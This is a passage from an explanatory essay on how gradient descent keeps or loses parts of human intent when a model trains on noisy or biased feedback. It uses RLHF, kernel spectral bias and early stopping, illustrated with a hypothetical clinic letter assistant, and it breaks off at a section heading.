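# Which components of human intent survive training on imperfect feedback

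## Human intent, feedback and the ways they differ

Developers shape the behaviour of AI systems largely through feedback. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Its developers then train it further on examples, ratings and comparisons that show how they want it to respond. The best-known form of this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems that are hard to specify. People can usually pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one.

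*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method's statistics, describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and uneven across raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reasonable raters can disagree, and that a rater may reward a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

The target is the function that would score or choose every response exactly as the people concerned want. The feedback is the labels, ratings or comparisons that the model trains on, and it equals the target plus errors. The trained model is a third function, which resembles the feedback but doesn't match it everywhere. The question is which parts of the target the trained model learns, and which errors it learns with them. Training may keep the broad, regular parts of what people want and drop the fine corrections.

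### An assistant for a clinic

A clinic might train an assistant to draft letters, using staff judgements of its drafts as feedback. The staff's broadest wish is for clear, polite letters to every reader. A narrower wish is for simpler wording in letters to patients than in letters to doctors. The most specific is a correction that the diagnosis must not appear in the subject line if the patient shares an email account. If one patient in fifty shares an account, this correction changes the right answer in few cases, but the reason for it also applies to patients the clinic has yet to meet.

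Real hospitals have a broader rule. UConn Health's *Guidelines For Emailing Patient Info* (2021) bar patients' health information from the subject line of any email, and give a subject line containing a cancer diagnosis as a bad example. Stanford University's *email policy* has the same rule. The imagined clinic's rule is narrower only so that it can serve as an example of fine detail.

The raters also prefer longer letters, whether or not the extra length helps the reader. Nobody at the clinic wants length for its own sake, so this preference is part of the feedback but not the target. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers published evidence of the same preference among real raters, and Lambert lists wordiness with flattery and formatting among the things that sway them. The preference can be slight, but a model can still learn it. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades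 of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones about 940.

That is what separates a systematic error from a random one, such as a click on the wrong button. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a finer division from psychological testing and survey research:

label = true value + item difficulty + rater tendency + momentary slip

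An ambiguous letter can mislead everyone who reads it. One rater may be stricter than the others all year, and the same rater may judge the same letter differently when tired. If the clinic averages the ratings of many people, momentary errors and individual raters' quirks shrink towards zero, but errors that everyone shares do not. The preference for longer letters is a shared error that depends on the letter, as ambiguity does, so adding raters would not remove it.

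Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, so if the intended behaviour is the simplest explanation of the feedback, a model may learn it despite scattered mistakes. But a systematic error can also follow a simple rule, such as "longer is better", which explains many ratings at once and lets a model that adopts it fit the feedback more closely. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues) divides the content of preference data into target features, which are the values people desire, and spoiler features, which are the values they don't. Length is a spoiler feature in the clinic's ratings.

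### How judgements become a model

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, developers choose a loss, a single number that is large when the network's outputs disagree with the feedback and small when they agree. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step a computer works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with further examples, often many thousands of times:

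new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

The training loss depends only on the feedback, not on the intent behind it. Training is also gradual. Developers can stop it at any point, and by then the model may have fitted some parts of the feedback but not others.

Fine-tuning is gradient descent that starts from an already trained model. The clinic would take a language model that can already write letters and adjust it on a much smaller set of examples. The labels can come from people or from another model. Whoever supplies them is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. Usually a strong model supplies answers for a smaller one, which Lambert calls distillation. Researchers also train strong students on labels from weaker teachers, and call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student ends up more accurate than its teacher.

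Liu and colleagues describe RLHF in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model on good examples. Next, they ask raters to choose between two responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model is usually another language model, modified to output a single score instead of text. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

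The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. If drafts A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If drafts A and B have equal scores, the reward model gives A a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice. Gradient descent therefore raises the chosen draft's score and lowers the rejected draft's, with the largest changes where the reward model had predicted the opposite choice.

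The formula uses only the difference between the two drafts' scores, so anything the drafts have in common cancels out. If both drafts name the diagnosis in the subject line, or neither does, the rater's choice gives no information about the clinic's correction. If half of all drafts name it, two drafts will differ on this point half the time. One patient in fifty shares an account, so about one comparison in a hundred can show the penalty's effect.

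The formula allows for raters who sometimes pick the worse of two drafts at random, but it has no separate term for systematic error. If two drafts are equally good and raters credit the longer one with an extra point for its length, the longer draft wins 73 percent of the time. The scores that best fit those choices give it a one-point lead, just as they would if it were one point better.

Real comparisons have the same ambiguity. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model gave only Jacob Zuma's name. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and recommended checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct and much longer, but the label alone does not show which of those qualities led to the choice.

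### Functions as sums of components

A complicated thing can be a sum of simple ones. A coastline, for example, can be built from a smooth curve that follows the general run of the shore, plus wide bends for the gulfs and headlands, shorter bends for the bays, and fine wiggles for the coves and rocks. A Fourier series does this with sines and cosines of rising frequency, but many other families of simple functions also work, including ones that aren't waves.

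The target for a letter depends on many features, rather than on one position along a shore. Statisticians split such a function into a constant, a main effect for each feature, and interactions between two, three or more features. *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables* (2013) describes this method, called functional ANOVA. The clinic's wish for clarity is a main effect, because clarity adds points whatever else is true of the letter. The preference for simpler wording in letters to patients is an interaction between wording and reader. The subject-line rule depends on three features together: whether the reader is a patient, whether the patient shares an account, and whether the subject line names the diagnosis.

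Splitting up a narrow rule has an odd consequence. Look only at letters to patients, which leaves two features. Let naming the diagnosis cost four points if the patient shares an account and nothing otherwise. For the moment, let each feature hold in half of all cases, independently of the other. Write s = +1 for a shared account and −1 for a private one, and d = +1 or −1 for a subject line with or without the diagnosis. Then

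effect on the score = −1 − s − d − s·d

When s and d are both +1, this comes to −4, and in the other three cases it comes to 0. For independent, evenly split yes-or-no features, the main effects and interactions are the terms of a Fourier expansion, as *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) explains. Without the last term, the interaction, the formula takes two points off for a diagnosis in the subject line, whether or not the patient shares an account. A model that kept the main effects but lost the interaction would apply half the penalty to every patient whose subject line contains a diagnosis. If only one patient in fifty shares an account, that general penalty falls to 0.08 points, which is almost nothing.

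A component's retained share is the fraction of its amount in the feedback that ends up in the trained model, from 0 to 1. Both the correction and the raters' preference for length have retained shares, although the target contains no such preference. If the raters never look at subject lines, the correction is missing from the feedback, so there is nothing to retain.

### Three meanings of "minor"

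Gradient descent receives no label separating the components people wanted from those they rewarded by mistake. A component can be "minor" in three senses, each involving a different mechanism, so it is too simple to say that gradient descent keeps the major components and drops the minor ones.

A component of the target is usually considered small if it makes scores vary little across all cases. If clarity is also worth four points, and half the drafts are clear, then clarity accounts for about fifty times as much variation as the interaction in the subject-line rule, because so few patients share an account. Small components are easily lost in random error. About ten of a thousand comparisons can show the penalty, and a few careless clicks among those ten may be enough to hide it. Losing the penalty would barely change the average score, so the clinic might not notice.

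A component that makes up a large part of the target can still be missing after training if it is hard to learn. Suppose every letter must carry a reference number whose last digit is a checksum of the others. This requirement affects every letter, but changing any one of the other digits changes the correct last digit, and a network may need far more examples or steps to fit such a function than to fit a preference for politeness. If the data run out or the developers stop training too early, the network won't have fitted the component. Researchers call the tendency to fit some components early, often the smooth ones, spectral bias.

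*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) separates the size of a target's components from how hard they are to learn. It studies kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new case from its similarity to old ones and also describes certain infinitely wide neural networks. Each label is the target plus noise, and the target is a sum of components that depend on the learner's measure of similarity. Each component has a weight, which measures how much of the target lies in it, and an eigenvalue, which measures how readily the learner fits it. The learner is badly suited to a target with most of its weight on components with small eigenvalues.

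Finally, a component can be minor because few people hold it. Some patients may strongly dislike letters that speak of a "battle" with illness, while most do not mind. This preference matters to those patients, and a network could learn it easily because it concerns only a few words. It is an idiosyncratic value if nothing that most people care about would predict it. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) distinguish such legitimate disagreement from annotation errors, such as a misread instruction, and object that preference datasets routinely merge several people's labels into one. If the labels are merged by majority vote, the preference is lost before training begins, and more training on the merged labels cannot recover it.

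Chew and colleagues account for such disagreement by modeling each rater's true value as a shared value plus a personal deviation. A label then counts as an error only if it differs from that rater's true value. A plain average treats the deviation and the error alike.

The subject-line rule is a small part of the target, but it isn't a minority view, since everyone at the clinic would presumably accept it once they heard the reason. More comparisons about shared accounts could preserve the rule, but they wouldn't help the patients who dislike the word "battle" if a vote has already removed their answers.

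### Corrections and exceptions

The subject-line rule is still a rule, however few patients it covers. But if one patient asked the clinic to address her by her mother's surname, that would be an exception, because nobody could guess it from the other patients. The assistant could get her letters right only by storing the fact. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses English verbs as its example. A rule turns "jump" into "jumped", but a learner has to memorize that "go" becomes "went".

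In their model, a fraction 1 − ε of the training labels follows a rule, and a coin toss decides the rest, which are the facts. Half of the facts agree with the rule, so a share ε/2 of all the labels contradicts it. Data from a rule plus ordinary random mistakes would look exactly the same, so the learner cannot tell which it has received. Only the evaluator knows which it is, and checks separately whether the learner applies the rule to new cases and whether it recalls the facts. In the clinic's ratings, one patient's surname and one rater's careless click can also look identical, so a procedure that stores every odd label will store the clicks too.

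A correction is easier to learn because its cases agree with one another. If raters mark down letters for naming the diagnosis when twenty patients share accounts, a learner that picks up the pattern can apply it to the twenty-first. But the input has to show who shares an account. Without that field in the patient records, some letters lose four points for naming the diagnosis and others lose none, and the learner has no way to predict which.

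## How gradient descent keeps some components and drops others

How much of a component survives training depends on how quickly gradient descent fits it and on when training ends. A simple formula gives the exact share retained by a learner that has a fixed kernel and trains on squared loss, the average squared gap between its outputs and the labels. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are to the learner, and so how much training on one changes its output on the other. The same formula describes extremely wide neural networks and roughly describes some ordinary ones.

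### From one training step to a formula

Suppose a model scores letters for the clinic and gives one of them a lower score than the raters did. A step of gradient descent adjusts the parameters to raise that score. The scores of other letters depend on the same parameters, so they move as well. Write f(x) for the model's score for letter x, y(x) for the raters' score, and K(x, x′) for the kernel. If the steps are very small, then

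rate of change of f(x) = average over training letters x′ of K(x, x′) · [y(x′) − f(x′)]

An error on one letter therefore moves the score of every other letter, and moves it further the more alike the two letters are.

In a hypothetical training set of two letters, both name the diagnosis in the subject line, and the only difference is that one goes to a shared email account and the other to a private one. Each letter has similarity 1 with itself and 0.9 with the other. If both scores are one point too low, correcting each error also raises the other score, and each score rises at a rate of (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. If one score is a point too low and the other a point too high, the corrections nearly cancel, and each score moves towards its label at a rate of only (1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.05. The learner therefore fits what the two letters have in common nineteen times as fast as it fits the difference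 between them, and the clinic's subject-line rule concerns that difference.

"Both too low" and "one too low, one too high" are the eigenfunctions of this tiny problem. Each is a pattern of errors that shrinks without changing shape, and the rates 0.95 and 0.05 are the eigenvalues. A larger training set has more eigenfunctions, but any pattern of errors is still a sum of them, and each one shrinks independently of the rest. Write λ_k for the eigenvalue of component k and r_k for the amount of that component still missing from the model. Then

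rate of change of r_k = −λ_k · r_k

A quantity that keeps losing the same fraction of itself decays exponentially, so after training time t the missing amount is r_k(0) · e^(−λ_k t). If the model starts at zero, the whole component is missing at first, and

retained share of component k = 1 − e^(−λ_k t)

*Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) gives this derivation for an infinitely wide network with unlimited data. Training time, t, is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. In the two-letter example, the model has learned 94 percent of the common part at t = 3 but only 14 percent of the difference. It reaches 95 percent of the difference at t = 60.

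In the formula, the retained share of a component does not depend on the component's size. A preference worth four points and one worth a tenth of a point have the same retained share if their eigenvalues are equal. Gradient descent eventually learns every component with a positive eigenvalue if training on the same labels continues, but in practice training stops before some of them are learned.

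Fine-tuning does not start at zero. There the formula applies to the gap between the feedback and the model that the developers started from:

final amount = starting amount + retained share × (amount in the feedback − starting amount)

A component that gets little training during fine-tuning stays roughly as earlier training left it. If the clinic stops fine-tuning before its assistant has learned the subject-line rule, the assistant will keep treating shared accounts much as the original language model did.

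### Penalties and small samples

Stopping early is one way to limit a fit. Ridge regression, an older one, trains to the end but adds a penalty on large coefficients. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, set the two side by side. With a penalty of strength ρ, ridge regression retains

λ_k / (λ_k + ρ)

of each component. If ρ = 1/t, the two methods behave much alike. At t = 10, components with eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 have retained shares of 1.00, 0.63 and 0.10 under early stopping, and 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09 under ridge regression. Ali and colleagues prove that with this matching, the expected error of early-stopped training in estimating the coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression. They work with continuous training on a linear model and make very weak assumptions about the data. So a developer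 who simply stops training has, in effect, imposed a penalty, and it falls most heavily on the components with small eigenvalues.

A shortage of labels has a similar effect, even on a learner that fits every label it has. Canatar and colleagues calculated what kernel regression recovers on average over the possible training sets of a given size:

retained share = Pη / (Pη + κ)

Here P is the number of training examples and η is the component's eigenvalue, which plays the same part as λ_k above. The remaining symbol, κ, is a single number for all components, and it solves

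κ = ridge penalty + sum over all components of η · κ / (Pη + κ)

The learner fails to retain a fraction κ/(Pη + κ) of each component. So κ equals the explicit penalty plus the sum of all the components' eigenvalues, each multiplied by the fraction not retained. A long tail of unlearned components therefore acts as a penalty on the others. As P grows, the learner retains more of every component, beginning with those that have large eigenvalues.

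Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Eigenlearning Framework* that the retained shares of a complete set of components never add up to more than the number of training examples, and add up to exactly that number without a ridge penalty. With eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and only two examples, Canatar and colleagues' formula gives shares of about 0.97, 0.77 and 0.25, which sum to two apart from rounding. Simon and colleagues tested the result on a circle of ten points and found that the shares summed to the number of examples exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide neural networks.

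Raising one component's eigenvalue can only lower the other components' shares of the budget. The shares depend on the learner and the inputs, not on the labels. If a learner's large eigenvalues belong to components that the target lacks, it will still use its examples on those components.

In *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, Lavie and Ringel (2024) rearrange a similar formula to find how many examples a component needs. The number is inversely proportional to the component's eigenvalue, so a component with an eigenvalue of 0.01 needs a hundred times as many examples as one with an eigenvalue of 1. Raising a component's retained share from half to nine tenths takes nine times as many examples.

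### From kernels to neural networks

Nobody gives a neural network a kernel, but the network has one. Its output for a given letter has a slope with respect to each parameter, which says how much the output would change if that parameter rose slightly. For two letters x and x′,

K(x, x′) = sum over all parameters of (slope of f(x)) × (slope of f(x′))

If the two scores depend on the same parameters in the same way, this sum is large and a correction to one carries over to the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this function in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel. In an ordinary network the slopes change during training, so the kernel changes too. The kernel changes less in suitably initialized networks with wider layers, and at infinite width it stays fixed. The formula 1 − e^(−λ_k t) then holds exactly for squared loss.

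Bowman and Montúfar bound how far real networks, which have finite width, can differ from the ideal. Their result covers deep networks of several common designs and applies to new inputs as well as training examples. The guarantee weakens as training continues. Keeping the same accuracy for twice as long requires about four times as much data and sixteen times the width, so the result is best read as describing early training.

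Bowman and Montúfar also estimated the eigenvalues of two small networks, one on handwritten digits and one on photographs. Each had a few very large eigenvalues and many small ones. With eigenvalues this unequal, the network has learned almost all of some components and almost none of others for a long stretch of training.

Researchers saw this order of learning before they could explain it. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves from 200 evenly spaced points. The slowest wave completed 5 cycles over the interval and the fastest 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest and fitting the tall waves first would have reduced the loss more. The term "spectral bias" comes from their paper.

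Slow waves have large eigenvalues when similar inputs are nearby ones. As in the two-letter example, the kernel averages the errors on similar inputs at each step. A slow wave has almost the same height throughout the neighbourhood, so it survives the averaging, while a fast wave is positive at some of the neighbours and negative at others, so it largely cancels.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of this for two-layer networks. They showed that the training error along each group of leading eigenfunctions shrinks at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue in the group, given enough data and a wide enough network. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the spherical counterparts of sine waves, and the network learns the simpler ones faster. A network can learn these even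 when it is too narrow to fit all its training labels.

Real inputs are spread unevenly. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) found that the time a network needs to fit a wave at a given point is inversely proportional to the density of the data there. If inputs of one kind are fifty times sparser than the rest, the network may take fifty times as long to fit the same wave among them. The clinic's patients with shared accounts are in a similar position.

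### How far the theory holds on real data

Developers use feedback about images and text, rather than the waves and spheres that are convenient for proofs. Canatar and colleagues compared two tasks with handwritten digits. A kernel taken from a two-layer network needed fewer examples to tell 0 from 1 than to tell 8 from 9. The eigenvalues were nearly the same in both tasks, but the target for 0 and 1 had more of its weight on components with large eigenvalues. The theory predicted both learning curves closely.

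That calculation required the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of the kernel on the actual dataset, which are expensive to compute. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found a shortcut. They express the target as a sum of polynomials in the main directions along which the data vary. The eigenvalue of each polynomial is then approximately

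a coefficient × the product of the variances of the directions it multiplies together

The coefficient depends only on the kernel and on how many directions the polynomial multiplies. This approximation predicted how the error of kernel regression falls with more data on three collections of real images, without direct computation of the kernel's eigenvalues. The approximation fails if the kernel is so narrow that it treats only near-identical inputs as similar, or if the data depart too far from a bell-shaped distribution. It worked better on complex images than on simple digits or tabular data.

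The formula suggests why narrow interactions are slow to learn. A yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.25 if it holds in half of all cases, but only about 0.02 if it holds for one patient in fifty. Before accounting for the coefficients, the value for the interaction between naming the diagnosis and having a shared account would be 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, a fiftieth of the value for naming the diagnosis alone. This is only a rough guide, since the approximation is weakest on data like the clinic's records.

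Karkada and colleagues also trained ordinary three-layer networks whose internal features, and therefore kernels, changed during training. They trained each network on a single polynomial and counted the steps it took to learn it. Ranking the polynomials by learning time gave the order that kernel theory predicts. But a fixed kernel needs time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the component's eigenvalue, whereas these networks needed time proportional to 1/√λ. A component with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller took about ten times as long instead of a hundred. So for networks that learn features, the fixed-kernel formula may predict the order of learning well but overestimate how much they fail to learn.

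Larger models are harder to test because their kernels are too big to compute. In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with a number computed from the gradients alone. It is near 1 when components with large eigenvalues account for most of the current fall in loss, and near 0 when those with small eigenvalues do. They trained language models of several sizes, all using the Llama 2 design, on simple stories. The number fell throughout training, and it fell further in the larger models, which also reached lower losses. Models that could change their internal features kept making progress on weak components after models with frozen features had stalled.

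These models predicted the next word of a story. The measure averages over the whole spectrum, so it does not identify any particular rule that a model learned late. Still, it is evidence that language models also learn components with large eigenvalues before those with small ones, and that a bigger model reaches smaller eigenvalues.

The same filter appears in the theory of diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) analyses a kernel setting in which the training time sets an eigenvalue cutoff that is inversely proportional to that time. The model has learned most of the components with eigenvalues above the cutoff and little of those below it.

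### Smooth in the learner's own representation

The formula contains only eigenvalues, which depend on the learner and its data, so networks don't necessarily learn whatever looks smooth or general to a person. They learn slow waves first when the kernel treats nearby inputs as similar, but not all kernels do.

*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) gives a simple counterexample to the rule that networks learn low frequencies first. The inputs lie on a line, and the first layer represents them so that the similarity between two inputs rises and falls as the distance between them grows. The network then learns waves close to a chosen frequency before slower ones. The paper argues that the bias is towards the directions in which the represented data vary most, and that a preference for low frequencies is one case of this.

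*The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) finds something similar in networks that map one function to another, such as the force on a system to its response. A linear network of this type learned frequencies in order of their strength in the training inputs. In another model, whose eigenfunctions each mixed many frequencies, the errors at all frequencies reached their lowest levels at the same time.

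Lavie and Ringel discuss a case in which the data alone determine whether a function is hard to learn. The parity function, a close relative of the clinic's checksum, multiplies together a list of inputs, each +1 or −1, and is notoriously hard to learn. But if the list has an even length and all its entries always agree, the product is always +1, so the hardest of the possible target functions is constant on that data.

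In the clinic example, nobody can tell from how narrow a rule seems whether the assistant will learn it. If the assistant represents "shared account" as a prominent feature of each case, the subject-line rule could have a larger eigenvalue than a broad wish such as a warm tone, which depends on many small choices of wording. If the assistant barely represents the distinction, it will learn the rule late or never. Developers can change the order in which the assistant learns these components by changing the optimizer and the representation.

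### What the filter does to flawed feedback

The formula makes no distinction between the target and the errors in the feedback. For a model that starts at zero,

amount learned = retained share × (amount in the target + amount of error)

In a small example, the target has three components: a broad preference that the raters overstate, a narrower one that they report correctly, and a fine correction that they report erratically. The random error in the third has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4. Training stops at t = 10.

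| Component | Eigenvalue | Amount in target | Error in feedback | Retained share | Expected squared error at t = 10 | Expected squared error after a full fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3, systematic | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.5 | none | 0.63 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.4, random | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.160 |
| Total | | | | | 0.158 | 0.250 |

The expected squared error for each component is the squared gap between target and model, averaged over the random error. In the third component at t = 10, the model is still missing nine tenths of a correction of size 0.2, which adds 0.033 to the expected squared error. It has also fitted a tenth of the random error, which adds 0.001.

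By the usual measure, the stopped model is much better than the fully fitted one, with a total error of 0.158 against 0.250. But it has lost nine tenths of the correction and kept all of the systematic error, which now makes up more than half of the total. A developer who looked only at average error would see an improvement and miss both problems.

The numbers are invented, and a network that learns features might keep more of the third component, as Karkada and colleagues' timings suggest. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Gradient descent learns a component with a large eigenvalue early, including its errors, whatever happens to components with smaller eigenvalues.

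Rahaman and colleagues showed this with real images. They trained a network to tell two handwritten digits apart after adding a wave to the labels, so that each label was wrong by an amount that depended on the image. The network fitted a slow wave at once and did worse on correctly labelled images. With a fast wave, it learned the true distinction first, and its best performance hardly suffered even if the wave was tall. In another test with fast-varying noise, the network came closest to the true labels after about 200 steps, then drifted away as it fitted the noise.

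Both waves were systematic errors, since each followed a fixed formula, but gradient descent filtered out the fast one for a while because its eigenvalues were small. So a systematic error is not guaranteed to survive training. It survives a short training run if it lies in components that the learner fits early. Raters' preference for longer letters probably lies in such components, because length is easy to detect and differs in almost every comparison.

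On average, random errors such as careless clicks spread evenly across components of all frequencies. The example puts the random error only in the third component to keep the arithmetic short. An evenly spread error would also do the most harm there, because the target is smallest in that component.

### The share that minimizes average error

Even a statistician who knew the size of every component and every error would discard most of the correction if they wanted only the smallest average error. Its loss therefore need not come from a defect of neural networks.

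Let a component have size a in the target, and let the feedback add a random error that averages zero and has typical size s. A learner that retains a share c of what it receives has two sources of error. It lacks a part (1 − c) of the target, and it has absorbed a part c of the noise. Its expected squared error is

(1 − c)² · a² + c² · s²

Raising c reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, which is where (1 − c) · a² = c · s². Solving for c gives

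best share = a² / (a² + s²)

Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, works through the same steps and calls the result the oracle estimator, since only an oracle could supply a and s. With a = 0.2 and s = 0.4, the best share to keep is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16), or one fifth. This gives an expected squared error of 0.032, compared with 0.040 for discarding the component and 0.160 for keeping all of it. In the three-component example, gradient descent kept a tenth, which is less than the best share, but its error of 0.034 is close to the minimum.

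Suppose random error of size 0.4 affects all three components equally. The best shares to retain are then 0.86, 0.61 and 0.20, and gradient descent at t = 10 retains 1.00, 0.63 and 0.10. The two sets are similar because, in this example, the largest parts of the target have the largest eigenvalues. When that holds, a network learns the components in close to the order a careful statistician would choose.

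The share of a component that gradient descent keeps no longer matches the best share when the component is large but has a small eigenvalue. If the third component had size 1.0 in the target, the best share would be 0.86, but gradient descent would still keep only a tenth of the component. The clinic's checksum is lost in this way, and the loss can't be justified by appealing to average error.

Better feedback also changes the best share of the correction to retain, without changing the share that training actually retains. If the clinic averages sixteen independent ratings instead of using one, the random error falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the best share rises from one fifth to four fifths. But the retained share depends only on the eigenvalue and the training time. It is still a tenth at t = 10, and the clinic would have to train until about t = 160 to reach four fifths. Cleaner labels make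 it worthwhile to train for longer, and that decision depends on how the errors are distributed.

Rasmusen shows that zero has no special role here. A learner can shrink its estimate towards any starting guess, and the best share of the gap to close is

(a − guess)² / ((a − guess)² + s²)

In fine-tuning, the starting model serves as the initial guess at what people want. If it already behaves almost as they want, the remaining gap is small compared with the noise in the feedback, and it is best to change the model little. Fine corrections often address gaps this small, since a good language model already gets the broad matters right.

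All of this depends on minimizing average squared error, which counts a mistake by its size and how often it occurs. It gives no extra weight to the privacy of a few patients. If the clinic thinks a diagnosis in a shared inbox is much worse than a clumsy sentence, it has to build that judgement into the scores or the loss, which in effect makes the privacy mistake count as larger.

### An error floor that more data does not lower

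With enough ratings and training, the model would recover the third component in the example. The error of 0.3 in the first component would remain, keeping the total squared error at 0.09 or above. Learning a 0.77 share of the first component would happen to give the right answer, since 0.77 × 1.3 is about 1.0, but a developer could not know from the feedback to choose that share.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, calculate the floor exactly for linear regression with inputs that follow a normal distribution. A student trains on labels from a teacher that makes both systematic and random errors. Its expected squared error relative to the truth is

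δᵀΣδ + τ² · d / (n − d − 1)

Here d is the number of input features, n is the number of training examples, which must exceed d + 1, and τ² is the variance of the teacher's random error. The vector δ lists how far the teacher's coefficient for each feature is from the true one, and Σ describes how the features vary together. The first term, δᵀΣδ, is the teacher's systematic error, squared and averaged over inputs. As n grows, the second term goes to zero, but the first stays the same because it doesn't depend on n.

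A student that trains on true outcomes has no such floor. Its error is σ² · d / (n − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. A biased teacher can still be the better choice if data are scarce and its labels are less noisy than the outcomes. Suppose there are ten features, the outcome noise has a variance of 1, the teacher's random error has a variance of 0.2, and its systematic error adds 0.05 to its student's error. With 111 examples, the teacher's student has an error of 0.07 and the other student has an error of 0.10. The two errors are equal at 171 examples. With 1,011 examples, the teacher's student still has an error of 0.052, while the other student's error is 0.01.

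The formula assumes that the student can represent everything the teacher gets wrong. Sudjianto and Burakov also analyze a student whose fixed representation omits some directions in the data. That student inherits only the systematic error that lies in the directions it can represent. The rest acts as extra noise in the labels, which more data can average away. The same restriction can also prevent the student from learning part of the target, so a coarser representation does not always help when the teacher is biased.

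They tested the prediction on 231,521 credit card complaints by training models to predict whether each complaint would end in a payment to the customer. A student trained on a simpler model's probabilities had the same decision cost as that model, while a student trained on the recorded outcomes had a decision cost 8 percent lower. Comparing the first student with its teacher would not have exposed the teacher's errors, because the student agreed with the teacher where the teacher was wrong. Those errors could be found only by checking against the recorded outcomes, which don't exist for many human preferences, such as how long a letter should be.

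## Whether longer training brings back the exceptions

According to the retained-share formula, a learner that keeps training on the same labels eventually fits every component with a positive eigenvalue. If the clinic trained its assistant long enough, the assistant would fit the subject-line correction that an early stop loses. It would also fit one patient's request to be called by her mother's surname, and every careless click. Whether longer training helps overall depends on how the late fitting affects the broad patterns that the assistant learned first.

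### Patterns first, single labels later

For years the usual view was that fitting late in training does harm. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs after replacing 20 to 80 percent of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on new, correctly labelled images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the random ones. The network learns correct labels sooner because correctly labelled images of the same thing push its parameters in similar directions, while similar images don't reinforce a random label.

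This account made early stopping a standard defence against bad labels. Developers keep some reliably labelled examples out of training, track the model's accuracy on them, and stop training when that accuracy peaks.

Small language models can go through the same two stages. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained one on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 percent of them with wrong sums. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct first digit for almost all of the corrupted sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers, and by the end it had memorized nearly all of them while still adding new numbers almost perfectly. About half the time, Du and colleagues could still read the correct digit from an intermediate layer, before a later layer replaced it with the memorized one. The model still used the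 rule for addition and had built its memorized mistakes on top of it.

Networks don't always learn the correct labels before the wrong ones, however. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, and used the whole training set at every step. Early in training, accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly ahead of accuracy on the correct ones. The same thing happened with several optimizers and with a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. Liu and Lu suggest that under this kind of training, a wrong label can have a stronger effect on the parameters than a correct one. In that case, stopping early would be a poor way to prevent a network from learning the wrong labels.

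### Networks that gain nothing from stopping early

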